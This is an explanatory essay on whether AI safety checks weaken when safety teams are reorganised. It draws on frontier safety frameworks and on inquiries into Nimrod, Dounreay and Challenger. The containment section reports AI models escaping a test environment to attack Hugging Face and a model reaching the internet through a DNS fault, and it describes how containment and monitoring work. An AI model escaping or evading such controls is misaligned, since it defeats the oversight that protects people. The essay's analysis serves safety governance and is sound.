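# Do safety procedures loosen when AI safety teams are moved or reorganised?

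## What does it mean for a safety procedure to loosen after a reorganisation?

Companies that build advanced AI models employ safety teams to find out how dangerous a model is and to keep it from doing harm in the meantime. The teams follow written procedures, some of them strict. Companies also reorganise these teams by appointing a new head, merging them with other teams, moving them to another division or disbanding them. The question here is whether a strict procedure stays strict after such a change.

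A safety procedure can loosen in practice, when people apply the written rule less often, less fully or with more exceptions than before, or on paper, when someone weakens its text. The structural explanation is that loosening follows from changes in authority, information, staff, money or who owns which tasks. The rival explanation is norm drift, in which a group gradually changes what it treats as acceptable without anyone deciding to change the rule. The best-known version is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing has gone wrong. A company can reorganise and drift in the same year, so it helps to establish exactly what has loosened before asking why.

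### What safety teams do

A safety-critical function is work whose failure can let a serious hazard through. The most familiar example at an AI developer is testing models for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the threats that developers most often test for: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The hard part of testing is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best, because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers put in too little effort.

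Containment keeps a model under test away from everything outside the test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that isolate the whole cluster of machines from the internet. OpenAI restructured these systems after July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source AI software. Alongside containment, automated monitoring systems watch the model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and alert a human when something looks wrong.

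Safety staff also advise on release. At OpenAI, this is the job of the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, and the company's leadership then decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together. Stop authority, the recognised power to halt a test, a training run or a release on safety grounds, can therefore belong to people outside the teams that hold the evidence, and advisers can lose influence even if their written powers stay the same.

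The safety framework sits above all this. It is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows the typical logic. A model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. In biology, according to the thresholds METR quotes, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. One way it can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

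The first such framework dates from September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so a developer that ignores its own published rule may be breaking the law.

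Frameworks give little procedural detail, so a rule about who must inspect what before a particular test begins would normally appear in working instructions that outsiders rarely see. Some frameworks do name a team. OpenAI's first, from December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A company that closes a team named in its framework should have to amend the text, but if the framework names only the task, the company can reorganise without changing it.

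### An invented example, and five kinds of change

Suppose a team at an AI developer tests new models for hacking skill. Some of its tests need network access, because a model cannot show that it can break into a server it cannot reach. The team therefore has a rule that no test with network access may start until a second person, who did not set up the test, has checked the isolation. The checker confirms that the model can reach the machines the test calls for and nothing else. The company then moves the team to another division, and the wording of the rule stays the same.

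Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses.

"Reorganisation" could mean several things for an AI safety team. The mildest is a new reporting line, where the same people do the same check but answer to someone else. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported for the Russian technology site iXBT that 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models would move in September 2026 from Google DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations.

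If a merger moves the isolation checkers into the group that runs the tests, the person who checks a test's isolation may come to share a deadline with the person who runs it.

In a dispersal, by contrast, the company divides one team's people and tasks among several others. Each of those teams may gain someone who understands isolation, but nobody sees all the tests any more. The Financial Times reported such a dispersal at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, though OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

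A handover gives a safety check to an outside body, such as a contractor or an institute. It is easily confused with outside review, which adds an observer but leaves the check with the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would become embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's internal systems and staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Regardless of how much access the assessors have, OpenAI's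 own staff still run the tests and its leadership still makes the decisions, so the arrangement is outside review rather than a handover.

Finally, a company may change owners, through a sale or a stock-market listing, while everybody keeps the same desk and manager.

Restructuring means changing reporting lines, or merging, splitting or closing teams, within one organisation. Transfer means moving a safety-critical function to another organisation or to another division of the same one. Some moves are both, such as Google's and the invented team's, which are transfers that also bring a new reporting line.

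### Four outcomes that "erosion" blurs

If somebody complains a year after the move that the isolation check has eroded, they could mean any of four different things.

Perhaps the company openly rewrote the rule. The new head of division might have changed "every test with network access" to "every test of a new model". Anthropic has openly rewritten its framework on a much larger scale. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that in early versions Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that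 if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Whether or not one accepts that argument, the decision has a date and a published text, so anyone can compare the old version with the new.

Rewriting a safety procedure can also tighten it. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was restricting network access and permissions across its research systems while preparing another version of its framework. Someone has to read the text of a new version to tell whether it loosens the rules.

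A procedure can also loosen when the rule stays the same but people skip it. Under a two-person rule, for example, tests might start before the second person arrives, or the second person might sign afterwards. Anthropic (2026), a log of the company's policy versions, includes a small case in a review of its first year under the framework. The company had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but the company first departed from the rule and then relaxed it by much more than the departure. Anthropic's account mentions no reorganisation. Rules also slip in teams that nobody has moved, so when a rule slips after a move, the move may not have caused it.

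A third possibility is harder to see because the records still show full compliance. The second person checks every test and signs every form, but the people who knew where isolation fails have left, and their successors look in the wrong places. A checker who has never heard of a leak through DNS, for example, won't know to look for one. The same review at Anthropic found something similar. Some evaluations had been run without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. This made them weaker than they should have been, although Anthropic thought it unlikely that they had seriously understated what the model could do.

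The remaining possibility is that someone removed a redundant step without reducing safety. If the new division's machines have no route to the internet, a second check of each test's isolation may add very little. Removing that check still counts as loosening by the definition above, because people apply the procedure less often. Evidence that a procedure has loosened is therefore not enough to show that danger has increased.

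It is hard to show that a check is redundant, though. OpenAI describes its protections as layers meant to reduce dependence on any single one, and in such a design every layer looks unnecessary until another fails. A check that has caught nothing may still be needed. Suppose that in one test out of 200, on average, the second check catches a fault that everything else would miss. The chance that it catches nothing in 100 tests is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so a manager who drops it after 100 tests without a catch has little evidence that it was unnecessary.

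### What one could measure

In the invented team, a person with access to the records could count or time several things before the move and again after it:

- the share of network tests that a second person checked before they started;
- the exceptions granted per hundred tests, and who granted them;
- the time spent on each check;
- the share of the checker's objections that the company upheld, by fixing the set-up or cancelling the test.

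Each of these measures can mislead if read alone. The share of tests checked depends on what counts as a test with network access, so a division that reclassifies half its tests as having none can report a perfect score. Exceptions may fall because people have become stricter about granting them or because people have stopped asking for them. A check may drop from forty minutes to ten because the tool has improved or because the checker no longer looks. Objections need two figures, the number raised and the proportion upheld, because a checker who expects to lose will stop objecting, and the low number that results can look like a good record.

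None of the four directly measures skill. To do that, one would have to deliberately break the isolation in some tests and see how many of these faults the checkers find. OpenAI does something related when it has teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment, but this tests the barrier rather than the person who inspects it.

Published frameworks address this kind of loosening only in part. Anthropic commits to keeping its practice in line with its periodic Risk Reports, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations. Its board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible non-compliance, and roughly once a year an outside party is to review whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. That review covers procedural compliance and explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, so it is well suited to finding skipped steps but could miss a decline in how well people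 perform the checks.

Because few figures of this kind are public, observers fall back on other signs, and the most tempting is the absence of accidents. An invented example shows why this is weak evidence. A team runs 400 network tests a year, and isolation is faulty in 1% of them. A proper check catches 90% of faults, and each fault that remains has a 5% chance of leading to an escape. If the team checks every test, the expected number of escapes is 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.02 a year. If it checks only half, two of the year's four faulty set-ups go unchecked and the checks miss another 0.2 on average, which leaves 2.2 faults and 0.11 expected escapes. The risk is more than five times higher, but the chance of a year without an escape falls only from about 98% to about 90%. Observers would therefore probably see no accident that year in either case, although anyone tracking the share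 of tests checked would notice the change within weeks.

Departures are also a poor measure of whether procedures have loosened. Someone who resigns may take rare skills with them, or may leave for more money and hand the work to an equally good successor. If a departing employee describes checks that colleagues skipped, that is evidence to weigh, but the resignation itself is only a reason to check the records.

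The same goes for a closed team, because the work may continue elsewhere. TNW gives two readings of the OpenAI case. A central team can become a place where people file warnings but do not act on them, and splitting its work can put the analysis beside the engineering. However, no single team then has a complete view. TNW also points out that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August, after the reported dispersal, which shows that somebody there could still hold a model back. But this is weak evidence about routine work, because stopping is easiest to justify when a model is at a critical threshold weeks after a public incident. Neither the closure nor the slowdown shows how many of that month's ordinary tests a second person had checked.

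## How can moving a team loosen a procedure that nobody decided to change?

The invented team that tests models for hacking skill has moved to another division, and its isolation rule is worded exactly as before. But according to the structural explanation, the check depended on more than the rule. The checker also needed enough standing to delay a test, current knowledge of the network, time to look, and a manager who wanted to hear about faults. A move can take away any of these without changing the rule's wording.

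### Six ways to weaken the isolation check

When a team moves, its checkers can easily lose the authority to stop a test without anyone noticing. Suppose that before the move, a checker who found a fault told the head of the team, who always held the test back. After the move, the tester and the checker may report to different managers, neither of whom knows that a checker can stop a test. Nobody has withdrawn her authority, but she would have to argue for it again, perhaps an hour before a deadline, and it is easier to let the test run and ask for a repair later.

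Information can also fail to reach the people who make decisions. Suppose the checker finds two faults in a month, both involving the same shared server. She reports them and the testers fix them. Her new manager writes in the monthly summary that the team has resolved all isolation faults, which is true. The executive who decides which tests may use that server reads the summary but doesn't learn that both faults involved the server.

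Diane Vaughan named this problem structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Large organisations divide work among specialists, who know their own part of it and pass summaries upwards. Each summary leaves something out, and the people who receive it often lack the training to see what is missing. From outside, the result can look like a cover-up, but nobody has hidden anything, so telling people to be more honest won't help. Moving a team to another division adds one more boundary for the information to cross.

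Some experienced staff will leave rather than move, taking their unwritten knowledge with them. A handover document contains only what its author thought worth writing down. Someone who has checked the same network for three years may not think to mention that engineers reopen a certain connection whenever they update the software, because it seems obvious to her.

Other tasks were never in anyone's job description. The engineers who run the network used to tell the checker, as a courtesy, whenever they changed the network. After the move, they assume her new division keeps its own records, while the division assumes the engineers will tell her. As a result, she checks each test against an out-of-date map of the network, even though both units do everything their managers ask.

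A smaller budget can make a manager reconsider the check itself. At 400 network tests a year and forty minutes a check, the team spends about 267 hours a year on checking, or roughly seven working weeks. If 1% of set-ups are faulty and the checker catches 90% of the faults, she catches 3.6 a year, or one for every 74 hours of checking. A manager who has to cut a post and has never dealt with an escape may think that is too much time. He can give the check to someone who already has a full-time job instead of abolishing it.

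Finally, the new manager may reward different things. If the old manager asked at every appraisal what the checker had found, and the new one asks how many tests finished on time, people will soon work out that finishing on time now matters more. The group's standards may then drift, but the drift will have started with a change of manager on a known date.

### What moved before the Nimrod crash

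On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he explained that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Enemy fire played no part. Much of his inquiry concerned the reorganisations of the eight years before the fire, which he described in the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* (2009).

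In the 1990s one senior officer, the Chief Engineer RAF, was responsible for assuring that every type of RAF aircraft was fit to fly. Five officers audited the groups that managed each type full time, sampling real decisions as well as paperwork. They reported directly to the officer who had delegated authority to those groups. The Chief Engineer also held periodic reviews at which the officers in charge of an aircraft had to justify its airworthiness to him in person, and one former official recalled that anyone who came unprepared would "get skinned alive".

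In April 2000 the Ministry of Defence merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force into one Defence Logistics Organisation, and in the same year abolished the post of Chief Engineer. Responsibility for each aircraft passed to a project team, one of about a hundred across the forces. The ministry wanted the leaders of these teams to be free to decide, so it removed layers of management that had audited such work.

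Airworthiness checks weakened. The Chief Engineer's reviews disappeared, and full audits became rarer and did not properly return until late 2005. Auditors still visited, but they tended to check whether a team was following its own processes. Some people in the ministry had regarded the full audits as an imposition and thought dropping them would save money. Haddon-Cave calls airworthiness an "unintended, but undoubted, casualty" of the changes.

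Haddon-Cave's evidence covers all six mechanisms, and the clearest example is a task that neither of two units carried on. Until 2002 the RAF had an Inspectorate of Flight Safety, whose staff visited air stations and talked to people of every rank. The ministry then merged it into a Defence Aviation Safety Centre serving all three forces. The new centre could audit only one level down, at headquarters rather than stations. Meanwhile the RAF ran down its own flight safety staff. Haddon-Cave thought this was presumably because the RAF believed the centre would carry on the Inspectorate's work, but the centre did not. Something similar happened in about 2005 to an office that had analysed incident trends and audited stations from outside. When Haddon-Cave asked at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, nobody seemed to know quite where that office had gone.

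The ministry was also close to a textbook case of structural secrecy. Maintenance crews recorded defects, and the RAF had once employed analysts to find patterns in the records. In 2004 another merger combined technical support for land, sea and air, and cut posts. The project teams could not do the analysis themselves or afford to buy it in, so the records of Nimrod defects still existed but few people could learn much from them. Elsewhere in the chapter, Haddon-Cave faults the ministry for failing to monitor trends in leaks before a leak destroyed a Nimrod.

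Authority also became harder to trace. Until April 2005, a two-star officer delegated responsibility for airworthiness to the leader of the Nimrod team. The ministry then removed that tier, so the delegation came directly from a four-star officer, who was far too senior to supervise the team leader closely. The two-star officer still made decisions that affected the team's business but was no longer accountable for their effect on airworthiness. The team leader told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned". The first three managers he reported to between 2002 and 2005 were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and only the fourth was an engineer.

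Officers' rewards had changed too. The first head of the merged organisation set a goal of cutting the cost of its work by 20% in five years, and ambitious officers on two-year postings saw that delivering savings led to promotion. The letter that gave the Nimrod team leader his authority in November 2003 placed great emphasis on the programme of change and covered his responsibility for airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs.

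Haddon-Cave links all this to the crash through the Nimrod Safety Case, a formal study meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that they were under control. It missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. He calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. He argues that cuts and reorganisation had distracted the people responsible for the study, and that weaker oversight left fewer others to catch their mistakes. He regards the organisational failures as a significant cause of the loss, but says they explain the individuals' failures without excusing them. He also holds BAE Systems, the manufacturer that helped write the study, substantially responsible, though the defence review had not reorganised that company.

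### What moved at Dounreay

One evening in May 1998, a contractor's digger cut through a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland where the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) once developed fast reactors. According to The Herald's *Major scare at Dounreay*, both the main and back-up power supplies to the area with the most dangerous work failed, the ventilation stopped, and the site evacuated 300 people. Power returned sixteen hours later. The Health and Safety Executive and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency sent inspectors in June and published their Safety Audit of Dounreay in September.

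Over four years at Dounreay, UKAEA had lost experienced staff and shifted work to contractors. Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient* (1998) reported that responsibilities for health and safety had blurred. The inspectors concluded that the changes had "so weakened the management and technical base" that UKAEA was poorly placed to carry out its main job there, dismantling the site. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* quotes this finding and adds that UKAEA had come to depend too much on contractors for key functions.

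The inspectors at Dounreay were worried about the operator's basic duty to know the hazards of its own plant and control the people working on it. No single check had lapsed there as the Chief Engineer's reviews had, but the inspectors suspected that UKAEA had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks", according to The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. An organisation that contracts out skilled work still has to judge whether the contractor has done it properly, and it may have lost the people who could tell. If the developer in the invented example hired a firm to check isolation and its own checkers then left, it would receive a signed form for every test but have nobody who could judge whether the test had been done properly.

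The audit also contains evidence for the rival explanation. The inspectors found that managers were "self-referencing", meaning that they judged the site by its own habits, and had accepted standards that the rest of the nuclear industry would not. That sounds much more like norm drift than a gap between two units. UKAEA accepted that it needed a change of culture but, according to Nuclear Engineering International, also stressed the audit's conclusion that the site was under proper control and "presently safe".

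### Would the trouble have come anyway?

Investigators who look back from an accident will often find a reorganisation, because large organisations reorganise often. If half of all hazardous organisations had reorganised in the past few years, with no effect on safety, two unconnected inquiries would still both find a recent reorganisation one time in four. A fairer test would compare the Nimrod team with the other hundred or so teams that went through the same upheaval, which Haddon-Cave's chapter does not do. If those teams also neglected their hazards, the reorganisation would look like the cause, but if most of them coped, the Nimrod team's failure would need further explanation.

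Dounreay is a slightly better case in this respect, because regulators had intended to inspect it before anything dramatic happened. The Herald's *Inspectors begin Dounreay safety audit* reported that they had planned the audit for the middle of 1997, postponed it to take account of UKAEA's own review, and then brought it forward after the events of 1998. However, an inspector's report had already criticised the state of the plant in 1997, so the site was in trouble by then. The audit team's terms of reference also included examining "the effects of contractorisation", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 May 1998 vol 312 c469W* (1998), a parliamentary record. Inspectors are more likely to blame a possible cause if they have been told to examine it, though they may still be right.

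Conditions before the change matter just as much. The military introduced safety cases only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, so the Nimrod study was a new procedure that people carried out badly rather than a stricter one that had loosened. The audits and reviews did exist before the change, but conditions then may have been less healthy than Haddon-Cave suggests. By his own account, the Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported in July 1998, almost two years before the merger, that the Nimrod force had too few people and declining experience.

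A self-published critic goes much further. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* claims that the ministry cut the airworthiness budget by 28% in three consecutive years from 1991, under a Chief Engineer whom Haddon-Cave praises. A companion page, *Airworthiness delegation*, accuses Haddon-Cave of wrongly dating the policy of saving money at the expense of safety to 1998. Both pages defend officers whom the Review blamed, so the figures need independent support. If the figures are right, airworthiness was already declining under the structure that the Review treats as a model. Some of Dounreay's problems also predated the reorganisations that inspectors blamed. The inspectors complained that almost nobody had worked in ten years on dismantling a reactor that had shut in 1977, but those reorganisations went back only four years.

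Hindsight affects the Nimrod evidence differently. Auditors examined the Nimrod team in February 2004 and again in September 2005, and approved of its safety management both times. Haddon-Cave mentions the audits to explain why he does not blame the team leader's superiors, but they are consistent with two explanations. The audits may have become shallow, as one would expect if the procedure had loosened, or the team may have looked reasonably sound to a competent outsider at the time, and its failings became obvious only after the crash.

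Haddon-Cave believes that the need for savings drove most of the reorganisation, and he admits that it is difficult to separate the effects of the ten changes that he thinks weakened the system. From the details he gives, though, I don't think the cuts explain everything. The loss of the data analysts looks like a budget cut that happened to coincide with a merger, and so, in part, does the loss of the full audits. But the safety centre could not inspect stations because the army and navy were apparently wary of a body that looked like the old RAF inspectorate under a new name. Removing the two-star tier did harm by separating decisions from responsibility for them, which would have happened however much money the team had. The two inquiries give good evidence that a move can loosen a procedure in the ways described, but almost none about how often it does.

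### Moves that tighten a procedure

Both inquiries led people to recommend or carry out further reorganisation. BBC News reported that Haddon-Cave wanted a new military airworthiness authority, independent of the ministry. RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* contrasts his report with the Gray report, another official review of the time, which called for extensive organisational change in the body that had succeeded the Defence Logistics Organisation. Haddon-Cave thought some reform of defence procurement was long overdue in 1998.

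One reason to move a team is to separate the people who check from the people who deliver. A project leader has to finish on time and within budget, while a project engineer has to make sure the work is safe. The ministry let a leader who was a qualified engineer hold both posts, and the Nimrod leader did. Haddon-Cave thinks the choice is too important to leave to the individual, because professional pride will tempt a qualified leader to take both posts. Consultants told the ministry in 2002 that it did not consistently separate the people who assure safety from those who have to achieve it, and the investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident wanted a similar separation at NASA. In the invented team, a checker who has always worked for the head of testing may find it easier to stop a test once she works for somebody else.

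Other moves bring the people who check safety closer to the work. The Independent reported that, shortly before the inspectors visited Dounreay, UKAEA was transferring 20 managers from contractors to its own staff and basing six more radiation protection advisers on the site. In April 2007 the RAF restored the senior engineering post at RAF Kinloss, which a pilot scheme had removed. Haddon-Cave credits the officer who took the job with greatly strengthening both engineering and morale.

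Dounreay's later history also suggests that a move need not do damage. By April 2008, when the site passed to a new licence holder, regulators had closed all 143 of the audit's recommendations, according to *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*. Dounreay later joined another nuclear company, Magnox. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British sites under rules that require them to manage organisational change, inspected Dounreay's handling of the merger and rated it green, according to ONR's *Dounreay* (2023). After a further restructuring and a change in who owned the site's plan for keeping track of nuclear material, inspectors rated the plan amber but its operation green, according to ONR's *Dounreay* (2025). Earlier inspections had found gaps in staff training, so the restructuring may not have caused the amber rating. ONR's *Dounreay*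 (2026) reports that the site's organisational capability was green again in June 2026.

It is hard for a checker to be both independent of the testers and well informed about their work. A checker who works for another division can refuse a test without hurting her own prospects, but she may know only what the testers choose to tell her. One who sits among the testers will hear over lunch that somebody changed the network in a hurry, but she shares their deadline and has to go on working with them. The safety centre of 2002 was independent but could not see what happened inside the stations. The Nimrod team leader, who could see everything about his aircraft, had a savings target to meet.

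The RAF's old audit team largely avoided the choice because its reporting line was separate from its access. Its five officers reported to someone outside the groups they audited, and visiting those groups was their full-time work. The team required five full-time posts, which made it an obvious target for savings. The developer in the invented example could copy the team's arrangement on a smaller scale by having the isolation checker report to someone with no stake in the test schedule, while giving her a desk beside the testers and her own access to the network.

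## How do strict norms drift while the structure stays the same?

Suppose the hypothetical team never moves. It keeps its manager, its budget and most of its checkers, but three years later a second person checks only half of the tests the rule covers. The structure hasn't changed, so the cause must lie in how the team works.

Three well-known and easily confused accounts describe what might have happened. In Diane Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, a group examines a warning and persuades itself that the warning is acceptable. In Scott Snook's practical drift, several groups each adapt the rules to their own work until their habits no longer fit together. In Jens Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary of safe operation, pressure to reduce cost and effort pushes everybody in the same direction, so nobody has to change their mind.

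### The O-ring decisions

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one of them a back-up, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch either ring. In 1986, the Presidential Commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger traced how they gave up that expectation.

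In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly under load, although the design required them to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He drafted two further memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either. In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working back-up. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once pressure in the motor had passed about 40% of its maximum.

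Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, burning 0.053 inches into it. Nobody mentioned the damage at the most senior review before the next launch. A year later, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable back-up and reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a back-up for such a part, so officials waived this requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but unusual cases.

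By 1984 the question had become how much O-ring burning was tolerable. After a flight in February damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. It cited a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. With that margin of about 5%, NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

One of the safety checks was making damage to the rings more likely. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to confirm that the rings sealed, and they had raised the pressure because putty in the joint could hide a bad seal. The air blew holes in the putty, and in flight hot gas jetted through those holes onto the ring. In the first nine flights, only one of the joints between segments had shown damage or leakage. After the pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the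 missions had damage or leakage in those joints. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because testing at that level proved that the seal worked.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and hot gas got past the first ring in a joint and heated the second. Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that listed cold as a factor but judged the condition acceptable. The most senior reviewers received only one page, which didn't mention temperature. In June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice what was thought to be the maximum.

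Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem must be dealt with before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the April ring must have been faulty from the start and that a stronger leak check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle, he should have doubted it for the other joints too. In December an engineer at Thiokol wrote to his project director asking him to have the problem closed in the tracking system, although no repair existed. Four days later the director sent the request to NASA. When the Commission asked the engineer why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error.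 Challenger took off five days later with its joints at 31°F, and all seven astronauts died when a joint failed.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little for the next flight. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in an official history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

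Vaughan disagrees about what the managers knew. In *System Effects*, a later essay comparing Challenger with a second shuttle accident, she explains why the danger was hard to see at the time. Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, so engineers concluded that their latest fix had worked. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it looked normal for the machine. Once a group has accepted an anomaly, that decision sets a precedent, and a newcomer who objects will learn that "this is the way we do it here."

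According to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's 1996 book, she concluded that nobody broke a rule and nobody knowingly risked lives. The claim that nobody broke a rule seems too strong. By the Commission's account, NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never heard of this one. But most of the decisions to accept more damage came out of reviews that the rules required, so an auditor who looked only for broken rules would have missed them.

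NASA's structure also changed during those years. The agency cut its safety staff and gave more of their work to contractors while flying more often. Challenger is therefore good evidence that norms can drift, but not that they would have drifted as far without the changes to safety staff.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. An AWACS, an aircraft that carries radar and air traffic controllers, was flying nearby to prevent this kind of mistake.

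The failure began with the day's tasking order, which tells crews what is flying and where. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the order gave no details of the helicopters' flight, so the AWACS controller passed nothing on to the F-15 pilots. The pilots had to make sure the area was clear of hostile aircraft, and they did not know that friendly helicopters were already in it. The helicopters had also stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone, so the fighter pilots could not hear them. The pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Mi-24s and fired.

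In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook tried to explain why almost two years of investigation, with virtually unlimited resources, had found no culprit. His answer was practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for a whole operation, often with its worst day in mind. On ordinary days some of those rules get in the way, so each unit finds a quicker method that works. For example, a crew that makes many short trips across a boundary has little reason to change radio frequency every time. Each unit still assumes that the others are following the rules, which does no harm until they suddenly have to depend on each other.

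Practical drift may give people nothing to argue about, unlike the O-ring damage, which NASA's engineers had known about for years and argued about. In the invented team, the testers might start reusing yesterday's set-up without asking for a new check, because it has already passed one. Meanwhile, the network engineers might start making small changes overnight without telling anyone, because they believe a second person checks every set-up in the morning. Either habit would be fairly safe if the other group kept to its rule.

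### Pressure towards the edge

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as bounded by three limits, beyond which the organisation fails financially, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work becomes unsafe. People have considerable freedom within these limits and constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Management pushes the work away from financial failure, while staff look for methods that take less effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety limit.

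Hardly anyone sees that edge coming, because a well-designed system has several layers of defence. A person who skips one notices no effect, and how much danger that creates depends on what people elsewhere have skipped. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made reasonable economies in the ship's design, loading, timetable and crew working patterns, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. He concludes that if somebody had prevented the final error, another would very likely have triggered the accident later. That is hard to test, since nobody can replay the events without the error.

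Beliefs matter less in Rasmussen's account than in Vaughan's. The invented team's checkers could remain convinced that the isolation check matters and still skip it because it takes forty minutes and the test is due at noon. Reminding them of its importance would help only while the reminders continued. Rasmussen makes the same point about safety campaigns, which act as a counter-pressure and work only while that pressure is kept up.

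### What fifty clean runs are worth

Drift becomes more likely if people treat the absence of accidents as evidence that a step was unnecessary. Suppose that skipping the isolation check raises the risk of a serious accident from 1 in 5,000 runs to 1 in 500. The team skips it fifty times and nothing happens. The chance of fifty clean runs is:

- with the check, (1 − 1/5,000)^50, or about 0.990;
- without the check, (1 − 1/500)^50, or about 0.905.

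A team that makes its work ten times more dangerous by skipping the check will still see a clean record nine times out of ten. That record is only 1.09 times as likely if the check makes no difference as it is if skipping it raises the risk tenfold. A manager who began evenly split between these two explanations should end up about 52% confident that the check makes no difference. For the record to favour that explanation by 20 to 1, the team would need about 1,660 clean runs, which would take more than four years at 400 tests a year.

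The space shuttle flew 24 missions without a loss before the Challenger disaster. Even if the true risk of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, the probability of 24 straight successes would have been about 0.38.

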